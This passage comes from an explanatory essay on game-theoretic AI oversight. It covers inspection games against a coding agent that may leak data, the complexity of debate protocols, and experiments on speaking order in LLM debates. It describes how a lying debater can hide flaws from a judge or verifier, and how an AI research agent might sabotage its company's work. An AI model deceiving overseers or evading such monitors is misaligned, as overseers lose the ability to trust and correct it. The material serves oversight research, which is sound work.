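An auditor can therefore start with the cautious order, in which the inspector moves first. If the company requires a 0.5 chance of catching a leak, this order is enough to prove that the simultaneous protocol meets the requirement. If it requires 0.9, the optimistic order, in which the inspector moves second, proves that no inspection strategy can meet it. A requirement of 0.6 falls between the two orders' values of 0.5 and 0.8, so the auditor has to analyse the simultaneous game, at least approximately. One way is to use a turn-based model in which the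 inspector announces a probability, in steps of 0.1, instead of an action. Announcing 0.4 guarantees a 0.64 chance of catching a leak, which meets the requirement.

Imposing the cautious order in the protocol itself would lower the inspector's guarantee from 0.65 to 0.5, because turns would be visible, and the company would gain only simpler arithmetic. Making the agent move first would instead raise the guarantee by 0.15, but only if the protocol could force an agent with something to hide to reveal its route.

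### Several rounds

With more rounds, the auditor works backwards as before, through what *Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2015) calls "stacked matrix games". If v is the list of values with one round fewer to go, the table at state s has the entries

Z(a, b) = r(s, a, b) + Σₜ δ(s, a, b)(t) v(t),

where r is the reward for that round. The simultaneous calculation takes the value of this table, while the cautious one takes the max-min and the optimistic one the min-max.

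All three operations are monotone, meaning that raising an entry of the table never lowers the result. Suppose the cautious numbers are no higher than the simultaneous ones with k − 1 rounds left. With k rounds left, the cautious calculation starts from a table whose entries are no higher and applies an operation that never gives a higher result, so its numbers are still no higher. By the same argument, the optimistic numbers are never lower than the simultaneous ones. Since all three calculations start from the same final payoffs, the bracket holds for any number of rounds. It also holds for discounted games and for reaching a target with no time limit, because the numbers converge to the true values as k grows and limits preserve the inequalities.

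The width of the bracket depends on what the auditor measures. Suppose the coding agent leaks something in every round and the inspector needs to catch it only once. The agent escapes n times in a row with probability 0.5ⁿ in the cautious order, 0.35ⁿ in the simultaneous game and 0.2ⁿ in the optimistic order. After three rounds, the inspector has caught it with probability 87.5%, 95.7% or 99.2%, so the bracket narrows from 30 percentage points to about 12. If the goal is instead to catch as many leaks as possible over ten rounds, the expected totals are 5, 6.5 and 8, so the bracket widens tenfold, from 0.3 leaks to 3.

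The cautious calculation also produces a strategy for the inspector, which is to always read the messages. The inspector can use this pure strategy unchanged in the simultaneous protocol, where it still guarantees 0.5 per round.

In hide-or-run, where the order of moves decides who wins, the bracket is useless because it runs from 0 to 1. But the two bounds coincide in games built from the determined tables that Bordais and colleagues studied.

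Santos (2020), in *Automatic Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Zero-sum and Equilibria Properties*, describes an investor who chooses a month in which to buy shares and a hostile market that can bar the investor from buying in some months, but not in the first month or twice in a row. Letting the two decide simultaneously did not help the investor, because the market could already work out when the investor would want to buy.

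Santos then added a second investor and made profits fall if both cashed in during the same month. Over three months in the turn-based version, the first investor could guarantee an expected profit of 3.75 by buying immediately. In the simultaneous version the guarantee was about 4.33, and the best strategy was to buy in the first month with probability roughly 0.49 and otherwise wait. The rival could no longer see when the first investor bought, so it could not be sure of buying at the same time. The turn-based figure was a correct lower bound on the simultaneous one, but about 13% too low.

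### When the order changes the outcomes

The bracket assumes that each pair of actions leads to the same result whoever moves first. This assumption can fail, which is partly why many people doubt the claim that moving first is a disadvantage. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Information-Flow Control via Protocol Composition* (2018) explains that in many real games the first player has an advantage because of preemptive moves, which make some of the other player's moves impossible. If two agents want the same lock, for instance, the one that moves first takes it and the other cannot. Changing the order then changes the results in the table. To get a valid bracket, the auditor has to fix a rule for ties, such as a coin toss, and vary only who sees whose choice.

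A turn-based model can also leave out an attack. Santos modelled a user who buys services from three providers that warn each other about unpaid bills. In an earlier turn-based model, the user had to finish one transaction, and the provider had to update its trust score, before the next transaction could start. In the concurrent model, the user obtained more unpaid services by ordering from several providers at once and leaving without paying before the warnings arrived.

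Reordering moves in the concurrent game cannot produce the turn-based model, because the one-at-a-time rule removes the overlap that the attack depends on. The turn-based model would be fair for a marketplace that enforced that rule, but an auditor who used it for one that allowed parallel orders would underestimate the losses. A cautious model would make all three providers decide before any of them heard about a missed payment.

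### Agents with mixed interests

When agents have mixed interests, even a correct reordering can mislead. Suppose two agents each choose a format for the data they share. Each gets 2 if both choose format A, 1 if both choose format B, and 0 if they choose differently.

If either agent goes first and the other sees its choice, the first picks A, the second follows, and both get 2. The two orders agree, so an auditor who trusted the bracket would conclude that simultaneous play also gives 2. But there are three equilibria when the agents choose simultaneously:

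- Both choose A and get 2.
- Both choose B and get 1, because neither gains by switching alone.
- Each chooses A with probability 1/3, and both get 2/3 on average.

The last two are lower than either order of moves predicts. In the inspection game, the agent used what it saw against the inspector, so hiding the inspector's choice could only help the inspector. Here the second agent uses what it sees to help the first, and hiding the first agent's choice removes that help.

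The bracket still applies to the payoff an agent can guarantee itself against a hostile opponent. An agent that must reveal its choice first can guarantee only 0, one that moves second can guarantee 1, and one that moves simultaneously can guarantee 2/3 by randomising. No equilibrium of the simultaneous game can give the agent less than 2/3, since it could always switch to that randomised strategy.

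### Solving the concurrent game directly

When the bracket leaves a question open, software can often solve the concurrent game directly. The main tool is PRISM-games, a model checker. Model checkers explore every reachable state of a model to test whether a stated property holds. Version 3.0, which Santos helped to build, added support for concurrent games. The user writes a module for each agent, listing the actions available in each situation and the probabilities of their effects. The user can then ask, for example, for the highest probability of finishing a task that agents 1 and 2 can guarantee whatever agent 3 does.

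For zero-sum questions, PRISM-games runs Shapley's update without the discount factor. Santos tested models with up to 3.3 million states and almost 18 million transitions, and each took less than two hours on a 2.1 GHz processor with 16 GB of memory. The table shows three of the zero-sum runs. Its times exclude building each model, which took about a minute or less.

| Model | States | Average actions per side | Most actions per side | Time |
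|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three users share a radio channel, with a deadline | 2,237,981 | 1.01 and 1.00 | 4 and 2 | 45 seconds |
| Two robots cross a 24 × 24 grid in 24 steps | 330,626 | 2.84 and 2.84 | 3 and 3 | 4 minutes |
| A user buys from three providers | 714,849 | 2.60 and 1.96 | 16 and 8 | 100 minutes |

The number of choices matters more than the number of states. In the radio model, almost every state leaves each side only one action, so there is little to solve. When the players have choices in nearly every state, Santos puts the practical limit at hundreds of thousands of states for zero-sum questions.

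Santos compares the values of turn-based and concurrent models but times only the concurrent ones. Turn-based models should take less computation. Giving the robots a fixed order would add about 940,000 states, one for each first move, but each update would only pick the largest or smallest of about three numbers. Parker adds that some tools compress turn-based models as decision diagrams, and that it is unclear how to do this for concurrent games because linear programming doesn't fit the format. Several actively developed tools also support turn-based games. It therefore makes sense to solve the game in both turn-based orders first, and to solve the concurrent game only if those results don't settle the question.

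The two orders can also be used to check the concurrent answer. PRISM-games is exact for a fixed number of rounds, apart from rounding. For unlimited play, it repeats the update until the numbers almost stop changing, which gives no bound on the remaining error. In hide-or-run, for example, plain updating from 0 gives the runner k/(k + 1) after k updates. The change per update falls below one millionth after about 1,000 updates, when the estimate is 0.999 and the true value is 1, so the remaining error is about a thousand times the last change. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (2025) addresses this problem.

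If the runner is an attacker, the estimate also understates the risk, because it approaches the attacker's true chance of success from below. A turn-based calculation in which the attacker moves second gives an upper bound instead, and turn-based values can be calculated to a known accuracy.

Questions about mixed interests take longer to answer. On the robot model in the table, finding an equilibrium for the same 24 steps took 29 minutes instead of four. PRISM-games looks for all the equilibria at each state, then keeps one with the largest total payoff. In one of Santos's tests, a single game with twelve actions per player had 523,251 equilibria, and finding them took 106 minutes.

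The user also has to choose which equilibrium to ask for. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) describes three cars that meet at an intersection and can each proceed or yield. The equilibrium with the largest total payoff gives them 5, −5 and 5. The one with the smallest differences between the cars' payoffs gives each car between −9 and −10, which is fair but nearly as bad as everyone yielding. With a shared signal that works like a traffic light, the fairest equilibrium gives each car 0 on average. An auditor who reports a protocol's equilibrium payoff should therefore say how the tool selected the equilibrium.

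### Uncertain probabilities

All these calculations assume that the model's probabilities are known exactly, but an auditor of AI agents would usually have to estimate them from logs or tests. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) extends PRISM-games to models that give a range for each probability. The tool uses the worst value in each range. If each of the inspector's four catch probabilities could be up to 0.05 too high, for example, the guarantee falls from 0.65 to 0.60.

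He and Parker treat the uncertainty as an extra player, "nature", that works against the others. They prove that a zero-sum game has the same value whether nature fixes the probabilities before the players act or after seeing their actions. Nature can pick a separate set of probabilities for every pair of actions, so a plan made in advance can cover every pair the players might choose. The tool can therefore put nature first, which needs less computation, and still get the right value for the other order.

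For zero-sum questions, using probability ranges at most roughly doubled the run time. A radio model with 2.2 million states ran slightly faster with them, in 71 minutes instead of 78, because the values converged sooner. With mixed interests, the run time increased much more, from 9 seconds to 48 minutes on a robot model with 20,450 states. There may also be no solution, because strategies that form an equilibrium for one set of probabilities may not form one for another set in the same range.

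## What can a debate settle with alternating, simultaneous or secret moves?

The judge of a debate wants the right answer to a question that is too hard to work out alone. Complexity theorists study this with two debaters of unlimited ability, Alice arguing for yes and Bob for no, and a judge who can do only a polynomial amount of work. A debate format settles a question if the debater on the correct side can win whatever the other one does. If chance or mixed strategies play a part, the correct side must be able to win with probability clearly above 1/2, for example at least 2/3.

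Although a game that is hard to solve makes an auditor's job harder, that difficulty is an advantage in a debate format, because a judge who watches two strong debaters play the game once can learn the answer to a hard problem.

### Alternating public moves

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. A judge working alone can settle the questions in P. If one debater, Alice, may offer a piece of evidence x, the judge can settle the questions in NP, because the answer is yes when *there is* an x that passes the judge's check. If her opponent, Bob, may then reply with y, Alice needs an x that passes *for all* y. Every further turn adds another "there is" for Alice or another "for all" for Bob. With a fixed number of turns n, the judge can settle the questions in Σₙᴾ, the nth level of the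 polynomial hierarchy. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle all the questions in PSPACE.

Suppose a judge who can check only one step must decide what state a deterministic simulation reaches after 2³⁰ steps, about a billion. Alice states the final state and the state halfway through. If her final state is wrong, at least one half contains an error, and Bob, who can run the whole simulation, names a half that does. Alice then states the state at the midpoint of that half, and Bob again names a half with an error. After 30 challenges, a single step is left for the judge to check. If Alice tells the truth throughout, Bob has no false half to name.

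Every problem in PSPACE fits this pattern. A computer with a polynomial amount of memory can run for exponentially many steps, but the contents of its memory always fit into one message. No problem outside PSPACE fits the pattern, because a computer with polynomial memory can try every possible debate one after another, working backwards from the judge's verdicts and reusing the same memory.

Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, surveys changes to the debate that leave this result intact. The class stays the same if random coin tosses replace one of the debaters. Condon and her colleagues (1995) proved that it also stays the same if the judge reads only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits of the transcript, provided that the debaters encode their statements suitably.

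### One simultaneous round

If each debater submits a single statement without seeing the other's, the debate can settle only problems in the class S₂ᵖ, introduced in the 1990s by Ran Canetti and by Alexander Russell and Ravi Sundaram. For every problem in this class, Alice has a statement that wins against anything Bob might submit if the answer is yes, and Bob has one that wins against anything Alice might submit if the answer is no. According to *Complexity limitations on one-turn quantum refereed games* (Ghosh and Watrous, 2020), S₂ᵖ lies within ZPP^NP, the problems that a randomised algorithm with an NP oracle can solve in polynomial time without ever giving a wrong answer. Theorists believe ZPP^NP is far below PSPACE.

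This format settles some questions as well as turn-taking does. If the debate is about where to go on holiday and the judge can rank any two destinations, the best destination wins whatever the other debater writes down. But if Alice submits a thousand-line proof of a false statement and can put the flaw on any line, Bob has to point to a line before he has seen the proof. He has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the flaw, whereas with turns he would always find it.

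Letting the debaters randomise doesn't enlarge the class. The reason is a theorem about mixed strategies by Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, which Ingo Althöfer found independently. If the opponent has c possible messages and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a player can get within ε of the value by picking at random from a list of only K messages, where

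K ≥ ln(c) / (2ε²).

This follows from drawing K messages at random from the optimal mixed strategy. Against any one opposing message, the chance that the list's average result falls short of the value by ε or more is at most e^(−2Kε²), which is below 1/c when K exceeds ln(c)/(2ε²). There are c opposing messages, so the expected number that cause such a shortfall is below 1. At least one list must therefore come within ε of the value against all of them. For the 10⁴⁷⁰ possible messages of 100 tokens, ln(c) is about 1,082, so a list of roughly 54,000 messages comes within 0.1 of the value.

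*On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games*, by Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues, uses such lists to remove the randomness. Each debater submits a whole list at once, and the judge averages over all pairs made of one entry from each list. If Alice could win with probability 2/3 by randomising, she has a fixed list that wins more than half the pairs against any list of Bob's.

The clear margin is essential, because Fortnow and colleagues also show that computing the exact value of a one-round game is EXP-hard. In their construction, a huge logic circuit computes the answer to the question. Alice names one wire and says whether it carries a 0 or a 1, while Bob picks a consistency check from a list. If the circuit's output is true, Alice can break even by naming a random wire and telling the truth. If the output is false, Bob can make her lose on average, but with m wires her average loss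 is at most 1/m. A short program can describe a circuit with 2¹⁰⁰ wires, and a judge would then have to notice an average loss of about 10⁻³⁰ or less.

### Many simultaneous rounds

Suppose the debaters submit sealed statements for many rounds, and each pair becomes public at the end of its round. This format can settle anything that alternating turns can, because the judge can ignore Bob's statements in odd rounds and Alice's in even rounds. It can't settle more, as long as the judge requires a clear margin. The short derivation that follows uses Lipton and Young's theorem but is not their own result.

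Let u(h) be an estimate of Alice's chance of winning after the transcript h. If h is complete, the judge's verdict gives it. Otherwise set

u(h) = max over lists L of min over b of (1/K) Σ u(h, a, b),

where L runs over all lists of K messages, the sum runs over the messages a in L, and b runs over Bob's messages. Choosing from a list is one kind of mixed strategy, so this never gives Alice more than the true value of the round. By the theorem, it gives her at most ε less. Like rounding errors in a game with a fixed number of stages, these errors add up without compounding, so with R rounds the final estimate is at most Rε too low.

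A computer can evaluate the formula by trying every list and every reply one at a time and following each to the end of the debate. It needs to store only one list, one reply and a few running totals per round. For ten rounds of 100-token messages and a total error of 0.1, ε is 0.01 and each list has about 5.4 million messages, which take up about a gigabyte, so the whole calculation would fit into about 11 gigabytes of memory. It would take far longer than the age of the universe, but PSPACE limits only memory.

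Simultaneity alone therefore adds no power to a long debate and takes none away.

### Private questions

The derivation works because every transcript is public, so the computer can solve each position separately and then discard it. If Bob doesn't know what Alice told the judge earlier, he has to act the same way in every position that looks the same to him, like a poker player who can't see the other hand. The computer then has to solve all those positions together.

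In the private version, which theorists call a refereed game, the judge questions each debater separately and decides what to pass on. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo (1992) gave an algorithm that solves such games in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, provided that neither player forgets anything. With polynomially many rounds the tree has exponential size, so these debates can only settle problems in EXP, the class solvable in exponential time. Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian proved in 1997 that they can settle every problem in that class, with a clear margin between the two debaters' chances of winning.

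Roughly speaking, secrecy helps because some computations in EXP use exponentially long memory, so Alice couldn't write out the midpoint as she does in the simulation. If the judge asks about small pieces of that memory in private, a liar can't easily tailor each answer to what the other side has said.

Keeping the debaters apart is not enough by itself, though. In *Parallel approximation of min-max problems*, Gutoski and Wu (2010) consider a judge whose questions are random bits and who uses no other randomness. Such a judge can't get beyond PSPACE, even if neither debater hears the other's answers. The questions don't depend on earlier answers, so the judge could finish with one debater before starting on the other. A judge gains the extra power by using both debaters' answers to choose the next private question.

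The number of rounds also affects what a debate can settle. With one private question to each debater and one answer back, the class is PSPACE. *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (2010) described the exact class for any larger fixed number of messages as an open question. RG(1) means S₂ᵖ in papers that, like that one, count a question and its answer as two turns, but PSPACE in Feige and Kilian's, which counts them as one round.

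A debate can settle still more problems if one debater forgets its earlier answers. Feigenbaum reports that if only Alice forgets, the class becomes NEXP, the problems whose "yes" answers have exponentially long proofs. If only Bob forgets, it becomes coNEXP. The judge can ask a forgetful debater overlapping questions, and the debater can't adjust the second answer to match the first. A designer can make a language model forgetful by clearing its context between questions.

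| Debate format | Questions it settles with a clear margin |
|---|---|
| One debater, one statement | NP |
| One sealed statement from each debater | S₂ᵖ |
| n alternating public statements | Σₙᴾ |
| Polynomially many alternating public statements | PSPACE |
| Polynomially many sealed rounds, each revealed afterwards | PSPACE |
| One private question to each debater | PSPACE |
| Polynomially many private questions | EXP |
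| Polynomially many private questions to a forgetful Alice | NEXP |

### Who commits first

A debate with sealed moves can settle as much as a debate with turns, but only if the judge ignores one side in each round. If a designer seals the moves in a protocol that works with turns and changes nothing else, the protocol can stop working.

Suppose the simulation is reversible, so that each state has exactly one possible predecessor, and Alice lies about the final state. In each challenge, she gives a midpoint and Bob chooses a half.

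- If Alice states the midpoint first, Bob always finds the false half and wins.
- If Bob has to choose the half first, she can always make that half true. For the first half she states the real midpoint, and for the second half she states the midpoint that leads to her false ending. She always wins.
- If both commit at the same time, Alice can hide the lie in one of the 2³⁰ steps at random. Bob has to guess the right half 30 times in a row, so he catches her about once in a billion debates.

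An honest Alice wins in all three versions. Honesty is her only good strategy in the first version, but in the other two she does as well, or almost as well, by lying.

The order in which the players commit to their strategies also affects how accurate the judge is. Cem Anil and colleagues introduced prover-verifier games in 2021, and Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day later built on them in their work on neural interactive proofs. In these games, a prover tries to get its claims accepted whether or not they are true, and a verifier, acting as the judge, tries to accept only the true ones. Suppose 60% of the claims are true, and each true claim has a proof that the verifier can check. If the verifier commits first to accepting only claims with valid proofs, the prover's best reply is to supply them, and the verifier is always right. If the prover commits first, it can refuse to send any proofs.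 The verifier then does best by accepting every claim, including the false ones, so it is right only 60% of the time.

If the prover and verifier choose their strategies simultaneously, both outcomes are equilibria. The prover can't gain by withholding proofs from a verifier who insists on them, and the verifier can't gain by insisting on proofs the prover never provides. Training the verifier first, then freezing it while the prover learns, in effect lets the verifier commit first.

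A third case is a claim with many parts. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into a hundred parts so that nobody can find the false one, and a critic who has to name it succeeds about once in a hundred tries. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed the prover-estimator debate in 2025 to avoid such obfuscation. One debater breaks the claim into parts and the other, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true. An estimator who suspects that one of a hundred parts is false, but doesn't know which, can give every part 99%. Here too, the estimator should commit to all the probabilities before anyone chooses which part to examine. Otherwise it could give an honest probability for that part and dishonest ones for others.

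Irving and colleagues tested a form of commitment with images of handwritten digits. Two players, both run by a search program, took turns revealing pixels to a classifier that could see nothing else. The honest player argued for the correct digit, and the liar tried to make the classifier choose a wrong one. In one version, the liar had to name the wrong digit in advance. In the other, the liar won if the classifier made any wrong guess. The table shows how often the honest player won.

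| Pixels revealed | Who moved first | Liar not committed | Liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 6 | Honest player | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |

Moving second helped in every case, but commitment cut that advantage from 14–17 percentage points to about three, without any sealed moves. The experiment was small and used a fixed classifier as the judge, so it shows only that commitment can achieve much of what people expect from changing the order of play.

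### When the judge runs out of patience

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) formally models debate before a judge with limited patience. The debaters, who know the true state of the world, choose their answers simultaneously and then take turns revealing N facts each. A debater's score is how much closer its answer is to the judge's final belief than its opponent's answer is. The debate is truth-promoting if optimal play always leads to the correct answer.

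In a simple example of how a debate can go wrong, two switches each have a 1% chance of being on, and the question is whether exactly one is on. Both are in fact on, so the right answer is no. Each debater may reveal one fact, relevant or not.

If the debater for "yes" speaks last, the judge ends up 99% sure of the wrong answer. If the first debater has revealed one switch, the last speaker changes the subject. Otherwise, the last speaker reveals a switch, and the first debater has no turn left to mention the other one. If the debater for "no" speaks last, they can answer the mention of one switch by revealing that the other is also on. Both debaters therefore talk about something else, and the judge stays at the initial 2%. With two facts each, either debater could reveal both switches, and the order would no longer matter.

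Kovařík and Carey prove this more generally. If the answer depends on at most N facts, letting each debater reveal N facts is always enough, but if it depends on N + 1, the error can be as large as possible. They also show that when the debaters play optimally, the worst error is at least half the difference between the judge's beliefs under the two speaking orders. A designer can therefore run a debate in both orders and treat a large difference as a warning. A small difference proves much less, since both orders may lead to the same wrong belief. For instance, the order makes no difference when the facts are independent pieces of evidence that add up, but the judge can still go wrong by hearing too few of them.

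The order of the answers is separate from the order of the arguments. In this model, any answer between the two beliefs is optimal. If a coin toss decides who argues first, a debater who gives such an answer won't lose on average, whatever the opponent answers. Seeing that answer in advance doesn't help the opponent, so sealing the answers doesn't change what either side can guarantee. This result depends on the scoring rule. If the judge prefers restaurant A to B, B to C and C to A, a debater who sees the other's answer can always name a restaurant that beats it, so the answers should be sealed. Kovařík and Carey's general definition has the debaters answer simultaneously, and they list sequential answers as an extension.

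### Optimal play and trained models

All of these results assume that both debaters play optimally, and trained models are nowhere near that. Irving and colleagues acknowledge the problem and hope that nearly optimal play is also nearly honest, but they call this hope "far from a solid argument". They also describe a cycle that could occur in training. Both agents learn to be honest and, with no lies to expose, forget how to expose them. One agent then starts lying again and wins for a while.

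In the original analysis, an honest Bob may have to run exponentially many steps of a simulation to find the false half. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater can always win in a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many. These protocols also handle systems that behave randomly, which the midpoint method can't. The guarantee is more realistic, but it covers only questions that an honest debater can answer in polynomially many steps, so it loses most of what made the PSPACE result impressive.

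Another reply is that debaters may learn good play by debating repeatedly. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, measure a player's regret, the extra reward that the best single message would have earned in hindsight. If both players' average regret shrinks to zero in a zero-sum game, their average play approaches an equilibrium. With N possible messages and T debates, a known algorithm keeps average regret to about √(ln(N)/T). With 10⁴⁷⁰ possible messages, reaching an average regret of 0.1 would take about 108,000 debates, ignoring constant factors.

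The algorithm adds random noise to the payoffs, then needs an oracle to find the best reply to the opponent's past messages. Without noise, no efficient algorithm can achieve low regret in every game of this size. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, adding noise improved some debates. But a language model is at best an approximate oracle, so this argument assumes that models find very good replies instead of assuming that they find an equilibrium. That is easier to test, because an evaluator can take a debater's past arguments, search hard for a better reply than the opponent's, and measure how much the judge's verdict changes.

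*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) treats good play as something a developer has to demonstrate. It considers an AI research agent that might sabotage its company's work, and argues first that the agent has become good at the debate game, and separately that being good at the game makes it mostly honest. The argument relies on guarantees that training explores enough of the possible strategies, and on continued training during deployment to keep the agent honest. It also assumes that the deployment can tolerate some errors, an assumption that a proof about optimal play would not need.

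## What happens when language models debate in turn rather than at once?

The proofs about debate assume a judge who decides only on what the debaters show. A real judge may also favour a side because of when it spoke. Some experiments with language models have found that judges favour the last speaker, others that they favour the first, and others that order has no effect. Much of this disagreement arises because the researchers measured different things.

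### Four models on 145 questions

The most direct comparison of the two formats comes from Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. They collected 300 questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. One was whether a scientist should keep working on an invention that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They kept the 145 questions on which four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash) each held a stable opinion whatever the wording. Every model debated every other, with three turns of up to about 200 words per debater, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winner.

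In the sequential format, each pair of models held 290 debates, two per question, with each model opening once. If order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 of them. A total of 163 wins (56%) would be statistically significant. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain. The exception was o3 against Gemini, where o3 won 76% of the debates, so there may have been few results that the order could change.

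Carro and colleagues suggest two causes. The second speaker gets an extra chance to rebut, since over three rounds it can answer three of its opponent's speeches, while the first speaker can answer only two. The second speaker also gets the last word, which the first speaker can't answer before the judge decides. In a simultaneous debate, each side can answer two speeches, and both closing speeches go unanswered.

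They also rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess, on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

| Model | Sequential | Simultaneous | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 107.6 | 110.7 | +3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 12.9 | +6.9 |
| GPT-4o | −59.8 | −35.3 | +24.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −53.8 | −88.3 | −34.5 |

The format hardly affected the two stronger models, but the two weaker ones swapped ranks. By these ratings, GPT-4o should beat Gemini 49% of the time in sequential debates and 58% in simultaneous ones.

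I am not convinced that speaking order explains the second speaker's whole advantage. In the sequential debates, the opening model chose which side to defend after reading a description of a judge who disagreed with its usual opinion, and it often switched to that judge's supposed side. But Carro and colleagues never gave Haiku, the actual judge, this personality, and told it to be objective. The opener may therefore have often argued for the view that Haiku found less plausible, leaving the easier side to the second speaker. Alternating which model opens doesn't solve this, because each may pick the harder side when it opens.

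Two of their other findings make this more likely. Models were less persuasive when they argued against their usual opinion. And in the sequential debates, Haiku chose the same side of a given question about 86% of the time, whichever models were arguing, so a debater's side mattered a great deal.

Simultaneous debate also makes it easier to correct for the order in which the judge reads the speeches. A judge may prefer whichever speech comes first or last, even if neither debater saw the other's speech. The experimenter can cancel this preference by showing the judge the same speeches in both orders and averaging the verdicts. In a sequential debate, swapping the speeches would put a rebuttal before the speech it answers, so the experimenter has to run a new debate with the other side opening, and that debate will contain different arguments.

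The experiment used a single judge model, and all the models are now several generations old. Since the questions have no correct answers, the experiment can't show whether the bias made the judge less accurate. Carro and colleagues prompted the debaters but didn't train them to win. A trained debater might exploit the last word much more, for instance by saving a misleading claim for the final speech.

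### Which speaker a judge favours

Another language model, GPT-4, showed a similar preference when it judged *British Parliamentary* debates in an earlier paper, *Debatrix* (2024). These debates have four teams, two speaking in the opening half and two in the closing half. GPT-4 always chose a winner from the closing half, usually the team that spoke last. *Debatrix* conjectures that when all the arguments are about equally strong, the last speaker looks more convincing because nobody refutes it.

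People may instead favor the first speaker. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read one debate about a detective story and named the culprit. Two models took turns over six speeches, one accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The readers were right 63% of the time when the truthful model spoke first but only 41% of the time when it spoke second, so the first speaker won 59% of the debates in which it was wrong.

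This is weaker evidence than it looks, because there were only four stories and each was run in only one order. The truthful side opened in two and the other side opened in two. If the two stories the truthful side opened were easier to solve, the same percentages could appear without any effect of order. Running each story in both orders would settle this, which adding more readers wouldn't do.

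The rules of the debate could also explain a preference for the first speaker. The readers had not seen the story, so the opening speech gave them their first account of the facts. The closing rebuttals could not introduce new evidence, which made the last word less valuable. The judges in *Debatrix* and the experiment by Carro and colleagues were models, but the subjects and rules were also different, so the opposite results don't show that people and models differ in general.

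In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found no significant difference in judges' accuracy between simultaneous and sequential debates. Weaker models judged debates between stronger ones on questions with known answers, including reading comprehension, mathematics and science. The main experiments used simultaneous turns, and a variation used sequential ones. The researchers concluded that any advantage from speaking second was unimportant.

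That result is compatible with judges strongly favouring the second speaker. Suppose a judge would be right 70% of the time without this preference, and speaking second raises a side's chance of winning by 10 percentage points. The judge is then right 80% of the time when the truthful side speaks second and 60% when it speaks first. If each order is equally common, the average is still 70%, but at least one debate in five would end differently if the speakers swapped places. Kenton and colleagues randomised which answer came first, so an effect like this could be present without changing their average.

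If the order of the answers isn't randomised, a judge's preference for one position can look like accuracy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found positional bias in its model judges. According to Kenton and colleagues, its runs that used only one order always put the correct answer first. A judge that tended to choose the first answer would have scored well in those runs because of that bias.

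### Experiments that chose simultaneous turns

Several researchers avoided the problem by making debates simultaneous from the start. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used two simultaneous turns and showed the debaters to the judge in random order. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to win debates about short stories that the judge could read only in quotations. This training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points.

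The researchers also gave the judge two one-sided cases whose writers never saw each other's arguments. This closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and a single adviser arguing for one answer. Hearing both sides therefore mattered more than rebuttal in this experiment, and a second speaker's extra rebuttal might not have told the judge much. Rebuttal could matter more with debaters who are better at finding flaws.

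In October 2026, Carro and many of the same colleagues published *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, for which they chose simultaneous turns because of their earlier result. They had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate questions about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life, and showed each debate in both orders across the experiment. About half the human judges started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

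People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they judged a debate on a question they had already answered. With a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but the change was not significant. Chance was 50%, so about half of the gain from debate only brought the judges up to chance.

Among model judges given no artificial prior beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, but the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. The study supports simultaneous debate as a way to help people, but because it had no sequential condition, it doesn't show that the same people would have done worse if the debaters had taken turns.

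### Agents looking for the same answer

Many systems have several models discuss a question and then vote. The models have no reason to mislead one another, and the main danger is that they copy each other's mistakes. Suppose three models each have a 70% chance of being right. If they answer independently, the majority is right 78% of the time. If the second and third models each copy the first answer half the time, the majority is right only 72% of the time, so copying removes most of the benefit of voting.

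Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, tested how much the order of turns affects such discussions. They put two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model in each team, and had all three answer in turn for four rounds and then vote. They ran ten combinations of models on 798 multiple-choice questions, mostly in science, mathematics and reasoning.

| | Stronger model first | Stronger model last |
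|---|---|---|
| **Team sides with the stronger model after an initial disagreement** | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| **Team's answer is correct** | 68.8% | 66.4% |

The first row leaves out discussions that ended on an answer neither side had given alone. Xu and colleagues call the pattern a first-speaker bias, but the stronger model being outnumbered may explain part of it. When that model spoke last, it had already read two answers from copies of the same weaker model. The researchers did not test it in the middle position, which would help separate the two effects. Even in the worse order, the team did better than the stronger model alone, which got 62.3%.

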